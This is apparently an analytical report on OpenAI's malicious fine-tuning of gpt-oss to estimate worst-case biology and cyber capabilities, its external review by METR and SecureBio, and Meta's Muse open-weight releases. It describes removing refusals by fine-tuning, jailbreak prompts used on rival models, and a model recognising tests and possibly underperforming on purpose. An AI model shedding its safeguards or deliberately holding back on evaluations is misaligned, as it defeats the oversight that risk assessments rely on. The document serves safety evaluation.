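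How reassuring this is depends on how far o3 itself was from the threshold. METR describes o3 as close to High in biology, since it had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had also begun to treat its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. So there was probably little room between o3 and the threshold, and the argument depends heavily on the two debugging tests.

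The team tried other ways to raise the biology scores. In one, many copies of the model answered the same multiple-choice question and the team used the most common answer, but this didn't help.

They also looked at what gpt-oss might have missed in its original training, for which OpenAI had filtered out harmful text and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They removed refusals from o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut, and found that it did about as well as gpt-oss on biology. They suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The evidence is thin, because the two models may differ in other ways and they don't report restoring the missing text to gpt-oss and measuring the result. They list as a limitation that restoring it might help.

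### How the fine-tuned model scored in cybersecurity

OpenAI reports in the card that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional-level challenges, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues found a slight improvement over the original gpt-oss, too small to distinguish from chance. (They label their intervals 95 per cent, but their footnote describes a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would cover 90 per cent.) They have no measured human baseline for cybersecurity, but expect a professional could solve most of the challenges.

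A harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must chain several steps into a complete attack. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty, and Wallace and colleagues expect that a professional could solve them all. Every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent without hints. OpenAI writes in the card that no model solved any scenario even with hints, whereas Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints". Either way, the models were far from able to carry out such attacks alone. But because they all scored zero without hints, the test cannot show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer.

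Wallace and colleagues explain why the cyber run achieved so little. There were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long computer tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, using tools incorrectly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues are not surprised that cyber-specific training did not fix these, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on general tasks of that sort.

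This explains the result well, but it weakens the result as an upper bound, because an attacker does not need secret knowledge of hacking to fix poor time management. Better general training methods or better supporting software might be enough, and both keep improving for reasons unrelated to cybercrime.

The team tried three alternatives on the hacking tasks, and none added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3:

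- supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts, both as they stood and after gpt-oss had reworded them;
- having gpt-oss propose several next commands at each step and pick the best;
- letting the model try a whole challenge again and counting any success.

Retrying is the one method an attacker can scale simply by paying for it. To estimate how far it could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores, in which the share of challenges solved within *k* attempts is

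1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* adjusts for similarity between attempts. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way, so retrying helps less. OpenAI uses this curve to estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges.

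The estimate is very sensitive to *α*. With an invented *p* of 5 per cent, the model would reach 75 per cent after 27 attempts if *α* were 1, and after about 730 if it were 0.5. The paper does not give the fitted values. According to the card, OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge, so if the curve comes from those runs, the estimate of 367 attempts is more than twenty times the number OpenAI ran. The estimate also depends on the 75 per cent target. A caption in the paper puts professional human performance at 50 per cent, although there is no human baseline according to the text. Under the same formula, with *α* no higher than 1, reaching 50 per cent would take at most about 180 attempts, half the estimate for 75 per cent.

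Wallace and colleagues argue that needing hundreds of attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-resourced group might manage that many when searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own machines. The second case is more worrying because the victim never sees the failed attempts.

### Below High, and little beyond other open models

OpenAI drew two conclusions from these results. The absolute claim is that gpt-oss stays below High even after malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues left the final decision on this to OpenAI's wider process, in which the Safety Advisory Group endorsed the claim. The marginal claim is that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from open models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the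 company can do little once the weights are public.

To support the marginal claim, the team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The main exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, even before fine-tuning. The team accepts that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

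OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same browsing tools. The web version of the card adds that OpenAI used jailbreak prompts, inputs designed to get round a model's refusals, to make the rivals answer the threat questions. Wallace and colleagues say they therefore underestimate what an attacker could get out of the other models. This makes the comparison cautious for the marginal claim, because a fine-tuned rival would presumably score higher and gpt-oss would add even less. They acknowledge that some models may be easier to fine-tune than others, so gpt-oss might have gained more than its rivals from the same effort. Settling that would require fine-tuning each rival in the same way, which the team says it lacked the capacity to do.

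The marginal claim also depends on when it is made. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison. It writes that the release of Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking partway through the work confirmed that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Each new release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could therefore reach High or Critical without any single one looking like a big step, so they want developers to weigh the absolute claim too.

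The authors changed the end of the paper's abstract for the ICLR version. In the August 2025 version, they wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the ICLR version, they wrote that the results had led them to believe the net new harm from release was limited. This claim needs less support from the fine-tuning run, because it can hold even if attackers do somewhat better than OpenAI did.

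### "Worst case" and "lower bounds"

The absolute claim holds only if the run came close to the most an attacker could achieve, and much of OpenAI's language suggests that it did. OpenAI put "worst-case" in the paper's title and wrote that it sought to understand "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". In the card, it writes that its biology tests used "maximum elicitation conditions". Yet a few pages later it writes that its cybersecurity results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better supporting software or better elicitation could raise them substantially.

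The remark opens with "As always", so it may be a standard caution that OpenAI attaches to all its cyber scores. It is also correct, because a test shows only the minimum a model can do. The two descriptions are consistent if "worst case" means OpenAI's best attempt to find the worst case. A reader who knows only the title would probably think the phrase means more than that.

In their limitations section, Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why the model's true maximum capability might be higher than they measured. First, their training data was small and had gaps. For example, it included many cryptography challenges but no real, previously unknown software flaws. Second, their supporting software was basic, although other researchers had improved results by splitting a hacking task among several cooperating copies of a model. Third, many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge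 than on reasoning, so training on additional text, such as the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might achieve more than reinforcement learning.

These gaps are hard to dismiss because the attacker OpenAI assumed could fill at least two of them, by collecting data in the harmful field and borrowing the better supporting software from published research. OpenAI's training infrastructure was very likely at least as good as such an attacker's, since few outsiders can match it. Its researchers leave open whether the same is true of its data and supporting software.

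These scores are all from 2025, and the comparisons are now out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Astra has since met the Critical threshold, but it is a far stronger model, so this does not show that anyone could bring gpt-oss to that level. Still, an attacker today could use stronger models than the o3 precursor that produced OpenAI's supervised training examples, along with another year of published work on elicitation. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to classify content, it decided that the earlier worst-case work also applied to them because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data in training them.

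## What did the outside reviewers of gpt-oss see, and what did they conclude?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its fine-tuning method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, who has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI writes in the model card that it engaged them to "independently review and validate" the method. METR published its own account in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. Most of what the public knows about the other two reviewers' work comes from OpenAI.

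METR did what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a methodology review. It examined how OpenAI ran the experiment but did not repeat it. It concluded that OpenAI had at least partly acted on each of METR's six most urgent recommendations. It did not give its own judgment on whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to the High level.

### What OpenAI showed the reviewers

METR lists three things that OpenAI shared at the start:

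- an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, with the method and preliminary results;
- a detailed description of the training data and the specific tasks;
- transcripts of o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model, taking the tests after malicious fine-tuning.

The reviewers then had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors. OpenAI describes the dataset details as non-public, so the reviewers could judge the choice of training material better than readers of the paper can. METR doesn't say whether the description included the number of examples, the computing power or the stopping rule.

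The results in the draft came from o4-mini because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments later, taking the reviewers' advice into account. This timing let the reviewers influence the experiments, but it also meant that they were commenting on a trial run with a different model. Training settings that suit o4-mini may not suit gpt-oss. METR judged the gpt-oss runs from the published paper and mentions no logs or transcripts from them.

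OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR calls the scope "intentionally narrow" and says it did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing the weights.

A limit of just under three weeks rules out some of the improvements that might matter most, though it is understandable for a company with a release date. Commissioning thousands of new training questions from specialists would probably take months, so a reviewer who found the biology data too thin could not have asked for that within the rules, even though an attacker would have no such deadline.

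### METR's seventeen recommendations

METR made seven recommendations about elicitation, six for additional evaluations, and three for other information. It also made one low-priority recommendation for a safeguard, which an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had allowed. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that judged the model against the High threshold.

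METR classed six of the 17 as highly urgent:

| METR's request | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and retested every model | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on biology data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA | Added the laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes | Implemented |
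| Plot how biology and cyber scores change with more computing per question | Published plots | Implemented |
| State what computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have | Described its assumed attacker in the paper | Implemented |
| Separate failures caused by refusal from lack of ability | Published scores for a version with refusals removed | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Justified ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partially addressed |

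Three of the six concern ProtocolQA, a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Correcting the test lowered scores, which makes a model look safer, so it helps that METR knew of the problem and accepted the fix. OpenAI also checked that the model never refused a ProtocolQA question and retested o3 with certain websites blocked.

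The extra training data brought the experiment closer to what a real attacker would do. Wallace and colleagues say they added the dataset because of a weakness they saw in their own first experiments, so METR may have reinforced an existing plan. The ProtocolQA score barely rose with the added data. OpenAI added the dataset after METR had received its description of the training data, and METR doesn't report learning how large the dataset was. OpenAI writes in the card that it tested such datasets "to confirm no harmful uplift", which is an odd aim for a run meant to find as much uplift as possible.

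The plots show how the model does when it gets more attempts at a question. METR credits OpenAI with providing them for one evaluation, a multiple-choice test of practical know-how on which the fine-tuned model already beat most experts. Wallace and colleagues also plot repeated attempts at the hacking challenges. They show no such plot for the two tests of debugging procedures, which are the main basis for OpenAI's reassurance about biology.

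METR's verdict on the assumed attacker is also generous. The passage it cites describes the group with the seven-figure budget and contains no separate assumptions about attackers with less money. METR may regard such a group as low-resource compared with a large AI company.

The scores for a version with only its refusals removed probably helped readers most, because without them nobody outside OpenAI could have seen how little the training on biology data added.

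None of the six urgent requests concerns the computing power spent on training, the number of steps or the stopping rule. One item in OpenAI's list of adopted recommendations, "fine-tuning performance verification", comes closer. Its name suggests that an outside reviewer asked whether the run was well tuned. OpenAI responded by agreeing on the settings with its own researchers, which gave the reviewers no new evidence about how good the run was.

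### How many recommendations did OpenAI adopt?

OpenAI reports in the card that the three reviewers submitted 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR writes that, according to the card, OpenAI incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations. The card has no separate figure for METR, so OpenAI may have given METR the number directly. METR's own table adds up to eight: five of the seven on elicitation, two of the six additional evaluations and one of the three requests for information.

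The difference between eight and nine probably comes from the criteria for High. OpenAI lists "We clarified the preparedness criteria" among its implemented recommendations, but METR considers that request only partially addressed and leaves it out of its total.

The other totals are harder to reconcile. If METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang submitted five between them. METR marked six of its own as highly urgent, so even if all five of the others were too, the total would be 11, not 12. OpenAI may have merged or reclassified some. The discrepancy matters little for judging how dangerous gpt-oss is, but outsiders cannot tell what happened to each recommendation.

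OpenAI told METR why it had not adopted the remaining recommendations. It published reasons only for the three urgent ones it turned down, not for the other eight. METR does not name the four additional evaluations that it counts as not implemented, so the public doesn't know which dangerous abilities, if any, METR thought OpenAI was failing to test for.

OpenAI gives these reasons for the three refusals:

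- **More elaborate supporting software.** A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model generate several candidate answers and keep the best one, on every test. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little from repeating the tests in full.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA.** A reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory troubleshooting too imperfectly to count towards the threshold. OpenAI kept it, writing that its removal would have left "a major gap".
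- **Combining models.** A reviewer asked for a combined score that took account of the questions closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse its test questions, apart from those on biological threats, so the result would reveal little.

The first reason is reasonable for the hacking tests, where OpenAI's trials added at most four percentage points. It is weaker for the debugging tests, because the paper reports no such trial for them. Wallace and colleagues also list their basic supporting software as a limitation, and they cite several papers for better designs, including one by Kang and others.

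The proposal to combine models seems to address an attacker who uses a strong closed model for harmless-looking questions and gpt-oss for the ones the closed model refuses. Such an attacker could do better than with either model alone. OpenAI answered that its tests would not measure this well. That is probably true, since most of them use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, but the combination could still be dangerous.

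### The thresholds that METR did not see

METR had asked OpenAI which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR acknowledges that this is consistent with OpenAI's policy, which lets the committee weigh all the evidence. The published paper still contained no clear criteria, so METR asked again. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the values, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

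Like o3, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat most experts on the threat questions and on practical know-how but fell short on ProtocolQA. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored above the human average of 40 per cent on a virology test written by SecureBio. If beating three baselines out of four were enough for High, both o3 and gpt-oss would probably qualify. OpenAI judged both to be below High, so its rule must be stricter than that or give extra weight to the debugging tests.

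This also suggests why the proposal to drop ProtocolQA mattered. Without that test, o3 would have outscored the experts on all three remaining tests, and OpenAI would have needed another reason to place it below High. OpenAI had one by the time of the release, because o3 also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored well below both expert figures OpenAI published for ProtocolQA, so the choice between them makes no difference for this model. If a later model scored between the two, the choice might determine whether it counted as reaching expert level, and outsiders could not predict the result.

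METR was working under a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI could presumably have shown it the thresholds without publishing them. OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold them, such as keeping developers from training towards the test, but METR doesn't report being given one. If the thresholds exist as described, OpenAI could easily have shown a reviewer a dated record of them, which would have settled whether it set them before seeing the scores.

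METR says that, ideally, a developer would pre-register its thresholds by publishing them and keeping them the same from one release to the next. This is difficult when a developer adds new tests, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench during this project. As a compromise, METR suggests that the developer update its thresholds regularly and share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses it.

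### The terms of METR's review

The nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's review and approval before publishing its post. METR reports that it made one material edit as a result but did not change its conclusions. In the passage on how OpenAI responded to the request for clear threshold criteria, METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats the content of drafts as confidential.

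Companies commonly keep drafts confidential, and METR disclosed the edit, but the missing sentence concerned the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met. Readers know that the draft and the published paper differed in some way METR thought relevant to the thresholds. The draft might have been vaguer, or it might have contained criteria that OpenAI later removed.

METR's report on GPT-5 went through a similar review, and METR (2026) wrote in June 2026 that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. OpenAI let METR publish its complaint about the thresholds, which suggests that the approval process does not remove all criticism. But readers cannot tell whether METR left anything out because it expected an objection.

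### SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned model

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about a model or provide further evidence for them. SecureBio's work fits this definition better than METR's, because it involved testing the fine-tuned gpt-oss itself. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI and SecureBio together ran four automated tests:

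- the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers knowledge needed to work with a selected set of pathogens;
- the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test;
- the Virology Capabilities Test, on troubleshooting virology experiments;
- World-class Biology.

In the card, OpenAI says SecureBio also gave the model longer biological design tasks, had it work as an agent on challenges involving DNA fragments and screening, and had experts manually try to draw out dangerous answers.

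OpenAI's two accounts of the results differ. Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across the four tests. In the card, OpenAI writes that the model remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both may be accurate, since the card also covers the design tasks and manual testing, which would reveal reliability more clearly than scores on short questions. The difference matters because OpenAI's reassurance relied partly on gpt-oss being weaker than o3, and the two scored about the same on the outside benchmarks.

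SecureBio's questions are a useful check on OpenAI's choice of tests, but they cannot show whether OpenAI trained the model hard enough. In the notation of the first section, SecureBio helped measure *s(d)*, the score of OpenAI's own run, but its tests give no information about *b*, the margin by which someone else's run might beat that score.

SecureBio also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than R1 with browsing. OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used for R1 introduced some uncertainty. Taken alone, the result suggested that gpt-oss would slightly advance the abilities of open models.

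SecureBio finished its comparison before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with those models in its own internal tests. The evidence for OpenAI's claim about marginal risk relative to the newest open models therefore came from OpenAI itself.

SecureBio has since published its own reports on some closed OpenAI models. Its account of GPT-5.5 gives the dates of its access, 2 to 9 April 2026, and states that OpenAI had disabled the biological content filter on the service. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* adds that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance but left SecureBio in control of its methods. A comparable account of gpt-oss would have shown how SecureBio itself described the comparison with o3.

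### Peer review and public criticism

ICLR also peer-reviewed the paper and accepted it as research worth publishing. Referees normally work from the manuscript, so they probably had about the same information as any other careful reader, without the data description that METR received.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to the release in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He praised OpenAI for seeking outside feedback and thought its choice of reviewers was reasonable. But he was unsure what the reviewers thought of the overall interpretation, and he did not accept that the evaluations ruled out the High level. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High at perhaps 25 per cent, and the chance for o3 at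 35 per cent.

These figures are one person's guesses, but the one for o3 matters for OpenAI's argument. Someone who thinks o3 has a one-in-three chance of being above the threshold will not be much reassured that gpt-oss is weaker than o3, however carefully OpenAI compared them. METR's later account would not change their mind, because METR did not assess whether OpenAI's thresholds were justified.

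Greenblatt was uncertain how well the fine-tuning had elicited the model's abilities. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for "low/moderate effort", meaning it had not undertaken a large research programme on eliciting biological abilities. This is consistent with METR's review, since the reviewers could only ask for work that fitted into 14 business days. It is less consistent with the "maximum elicitation conditions" that OpenAI describes in the card.

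Greenblatt tentatively supported the release. He estimated that it might cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but he expected it to prevent more deaths in the longer term, partly by helping safety research. He also found the evidence for the marginal claim fairly strong, but objected that the absolute level of danger matters more for avoiding a race between developers.

Others in the discussion disagreed about how to read the scores. One thought that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss so heavily to benchmarks that it was much less capable than it looked and posed almost no risk. If so, OpenAI's scores overstate the danger, which is the safer error. Another, who had laboratory experience, argued that written tests don't measure physical skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating a sample, so nobody really knows how much risk such models pose.

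The critics' doubts about data filtering bear most directly on whether OpenAI's fine-tuning run was strong enough, because the run did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Greenblatt guessed that the filter did very little, since gpt-oss seemed no worse at biology than comparable models, but he gave a 40 per cent chance that it had a large effect. If it did, an attacker who restored the missing text might gain abilities that OpenAI's run never tested. Another commenter complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how much effort it put into filtering, how much data it removed or how sophisticated the filter was, and thought that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets.

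## What have other developers of open-weight models reported?

Since the release of gpt-oss, Meta has published the weights of two models in its Muse family. Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop, came out in August 2026. Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model to date, followed on 15 October. Meta reported biology scores for Glimmer but none for a version with extra training in biology, and its announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention elicitation fine-tuning. Meta may still have done such training, since companies do not report every test they run, but neither document describes a run that an outsider could examine, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

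Both models are derived from Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta wrote about at length. Meta's case for Glimmer depends partly on its findings about Muse Spark.

### How Meta tested the closed Muse Spark

Under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta rates a model high risk if its capabilities could substantially contribute to any threat scenario that Meta associates with a catastrophe. Meta releases such a model only after adding safeguards that bring the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta judged that Muse Spark probably reached high risk in chemistry and biology. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect persistent misuse, and released it in its Meta AI assistant. In June, Meta found the same safeguards adequate for another version, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety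 and Preparedness Report* (2026).

A developer that concedes its model has reached the threshold doesn't need to show how well it elicited the model's abilities. In cybersecurity, however, Meta rated Muse Spark moderate or lower, mainly because it saw a "substantial gap" between the model's hacking ability and what the threat scenarios required. That rating depends on how hard Meta tried to elicit that ability.

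Ten weeks later, Meta could no longer rule out that the next version posed a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the new model, which Meta built on the old one, a score of 92.9 per cent on the Cybench hacking challenges at the first attempt, up from 65.4. The score rose from 43.5 to 59.0 per cent on CyberGym, a harder set, but only from 0 to 0.5 per cent on CyScenarioBench, which requires attacks in several stages.

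Meta may have done much more than fine-tune the model, so the 27.5-point gain on Cybench doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve. But if most of that gain came from further training, the margin *b* on that test was very large for someone with Meta's resources. OpenAI's cyber run on gpt-oss had produced no gain distinguishable from chance.

Meta writes that its evaluations are meant to give "realistic estimates of model capabilities under maximum elicitation". For Muse Spark 1.1, it reports up to three configurations: the model by itself, the model with the safeguards on Meta's services, and a helpful-only variant that never went through refusal training. Meta did not train any of them to be better at biology or hacking.

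Meta's helpful-only variant, which it calls an "upper-bound baseline", is an upper bound only on the skills the model already has. On OpenAI's four biology tests, gpt-oss with browsing and biology training scored 2 to 9 points higher than gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. Meta gives its models tools in some tests, which may capture some of that gain.

Meta also discards refused questions before scoring, whereas OpenAI counted them as failures. Discarding them measures ability better if the model refuses only a few. But if it refuses mainly the most dangerous questions, the score covers only the others, and the helpful-only variant is the better guide.

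A score can also understate a model's ability if the model recognises the test and holds back. Apollo Research, which tested Muse Spark for Meta, found the highest rate of test recognition it had observed. Meta followed up and found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta did not find enough evidence that the model deliberately underperformed, but acknowledged that a sophisticated enough model could make its results look credible. Fine-tuning the model on the tested skill would be a useful check, because a model rewarded for succeeding probably has less room to hold back.

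Meta also had outside help with cybersecurity testing. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of the closed model on CyScenarioBench and on shorter tasks, both designed by Irregular.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one called Muse Spark. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Meta's *Muse Glimmer* collection offers the full weights "for fine-tuning and research".

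Meta writes in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version, that Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under its policy because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's preparedness team assessed it anyway as a precaution and rated it moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, in cybersecurity, and in loss of control, the risk that people could no longer oversee AI systems reliably. Only the chemistry and biology rating comes from tests of Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same ratings.

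OpenAI made a similar argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3, but it had fine-tuned gpt-oss first. Meta's inference is sensible for Glimmer as released, since a small model is unlikely to hack better than the larger one it learned from. The inference is weaker for a model that anyone can retrain. Meta based its cybersecurity rating of Muse Spark 1.0 mainly on the model's limited ability, but it also cited the model's refusals and a system for monitoring misuse. Nobody monitors a copy on a private computer.

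A direct hacking test of Glimmer is also desirable because Glimmer may be better than gpt-oss at long computer tasks. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking tests, where it scored poorly, to weaknesses in such tasks. Meta designed Glimmer for long tasks with tools and lists recovery from failed tool calls among its strengths. Meta had already run its hacking tests on Muse Spark and could presumably have run them on Glimmer too.

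Meta did measure Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology. *Optime-30B*, a Hugging Face repository by arpecious, reproduces the card in full, including Meta's scores for three other open-weight models. The table shows these scores beside those of the two closed Muse Spark models from the July report, all as percentages.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (Google) | Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
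|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

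The first three tests are among those SecureBio and OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. All six models scored between 84.8 and 89.1 on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so that part hardly distinguishes them.

Meta concludes that Glimmer is about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones, so its release is "unlikely to materially enable new threats". Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its Chinese rivals, this is a claim about how much risk the release adds beyond existing models. But OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, which made its comparison cautious. Meta doesn't report testing a fine-tuned Glimmer, so its comparison lacks that safety margin.

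Fine-tuning probably wouldn't change the models' order on most of these tests. Kimi K3 leads Glimmer by 7 to 17 points on the first three, more than biology training added to any of gpt-oss's scores. But on ProtocolQA, Kimi K3 leads by only 1.7 points, and Glimmer is the best of the three small models.

ProtocolQA was central to OpenAI's reassurance about biology, but it can't provide the same reassurance about Glimmer. Glimmer scored 80.2 per cent, while OpenAI reported 28.2 per cent for its fine-tuned gpt-oss and 54 per cent for strong human experts. The two companies probably used different versions of the test or marked it differently. In Meta's July report, OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.5 scored 78.2 per cent, slightly below Glimmer. Because the test puts Glimmer, a laptop model, level with GPT-5.5, it can't show that Glimmer is weak. The card also gives no human scores for comparison.

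Meta also ran its own tests of Glimmer on the bottlenecks that would otherwise stop real attackers. In the card, it reports a rating of moderate or lower from these tests but no scores, and it refers readers to the April report for the method.

### Muse Spark Open

On the day Glimmer came out, Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*. Meta released them about nine weeks later. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* covers the release, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's own PyTorch team, confirms that the model was Muse Spark 1.2. The open version has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

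Meta did not release the exact model its customers had been using. The PyTorch team writes that Meta gave the open version extra safety training, and that this version shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3. An outsider would therefore need to know which of these versions Meta used in its dangerous-capability tests. This is the starting-checkpoint question from the list of ten details.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety in three short paragraphs. Meta says that the model received additional safety training because open weights carry their own considerations, that the results show strong safeguards, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta puts detailed results in the model card and promises a full evaluation report soon.

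The sentence about thresholds has two possible meanings. Meta might have found that the model stays below high risk even without safeguards, an upper-bound claim that would need evidence from fine-tuning. Or it might have found, as it did with the closed versions, that the model reaches high risk by itself and that safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

The announcement does not make clear which Meta meant, but its emphasis on safeguards suggests that Meta relied on them at least in part. The PyTorch team says the extra training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". In July, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Unless version 1.2 is weaker in those fields, or Meta removed some of its knowledge before releasing it, the open model presumably has abilities that would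 count as high risk under Meta's July policy.

If so, the release depends on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests after other people download it. Meta's safeguards for the closed models included monitoring for persistent misuse and long-term patterns in users' requests, which Meta can't do for a copy on someone else's machine. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but fine-tuning removed the refusals of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make this burdensome.

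Safety training that resists clever prompts may do little against fine-tuning. To test this, a developer could train the released model on harmful requests, as an attacker would, and report how many steps it took before the model stopped refusing. Meta's announcement doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't state the model's risk level before safeguards, which would tell readers which of the two meanings applies.

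The policy may also have changed. In October Meta referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", whereas its earlier reports applied the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Readers would have to compare the two policies to know whether the release thresholds are the same as in July.

### Other companies' open models in Meta's tests

Meta's scores are also evidence about models that other companies have released. In the table above, Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark 1.0 on three of the six tests and trailed it on the other three by 1.4 to 5.4 points. Meta had judged Muse Spark 1.0 likely to be at high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. If that rating had depended only on these tests, Kimi K3 would probably deserve it too. Users can also download Kimi K3 and run it without any outside safeguards. Meta's card doesn't draw this conclusion and includes Kimi K3 only "for context".

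The comparison is rough, because differences of a few points mean little unless Meta tested the models in the same way, and its methods seem to have changed between reports. On a test of biological design tools, Meta reported a score of 46.2 per cent for Muse Spark in April but 39.2 per cent in July.

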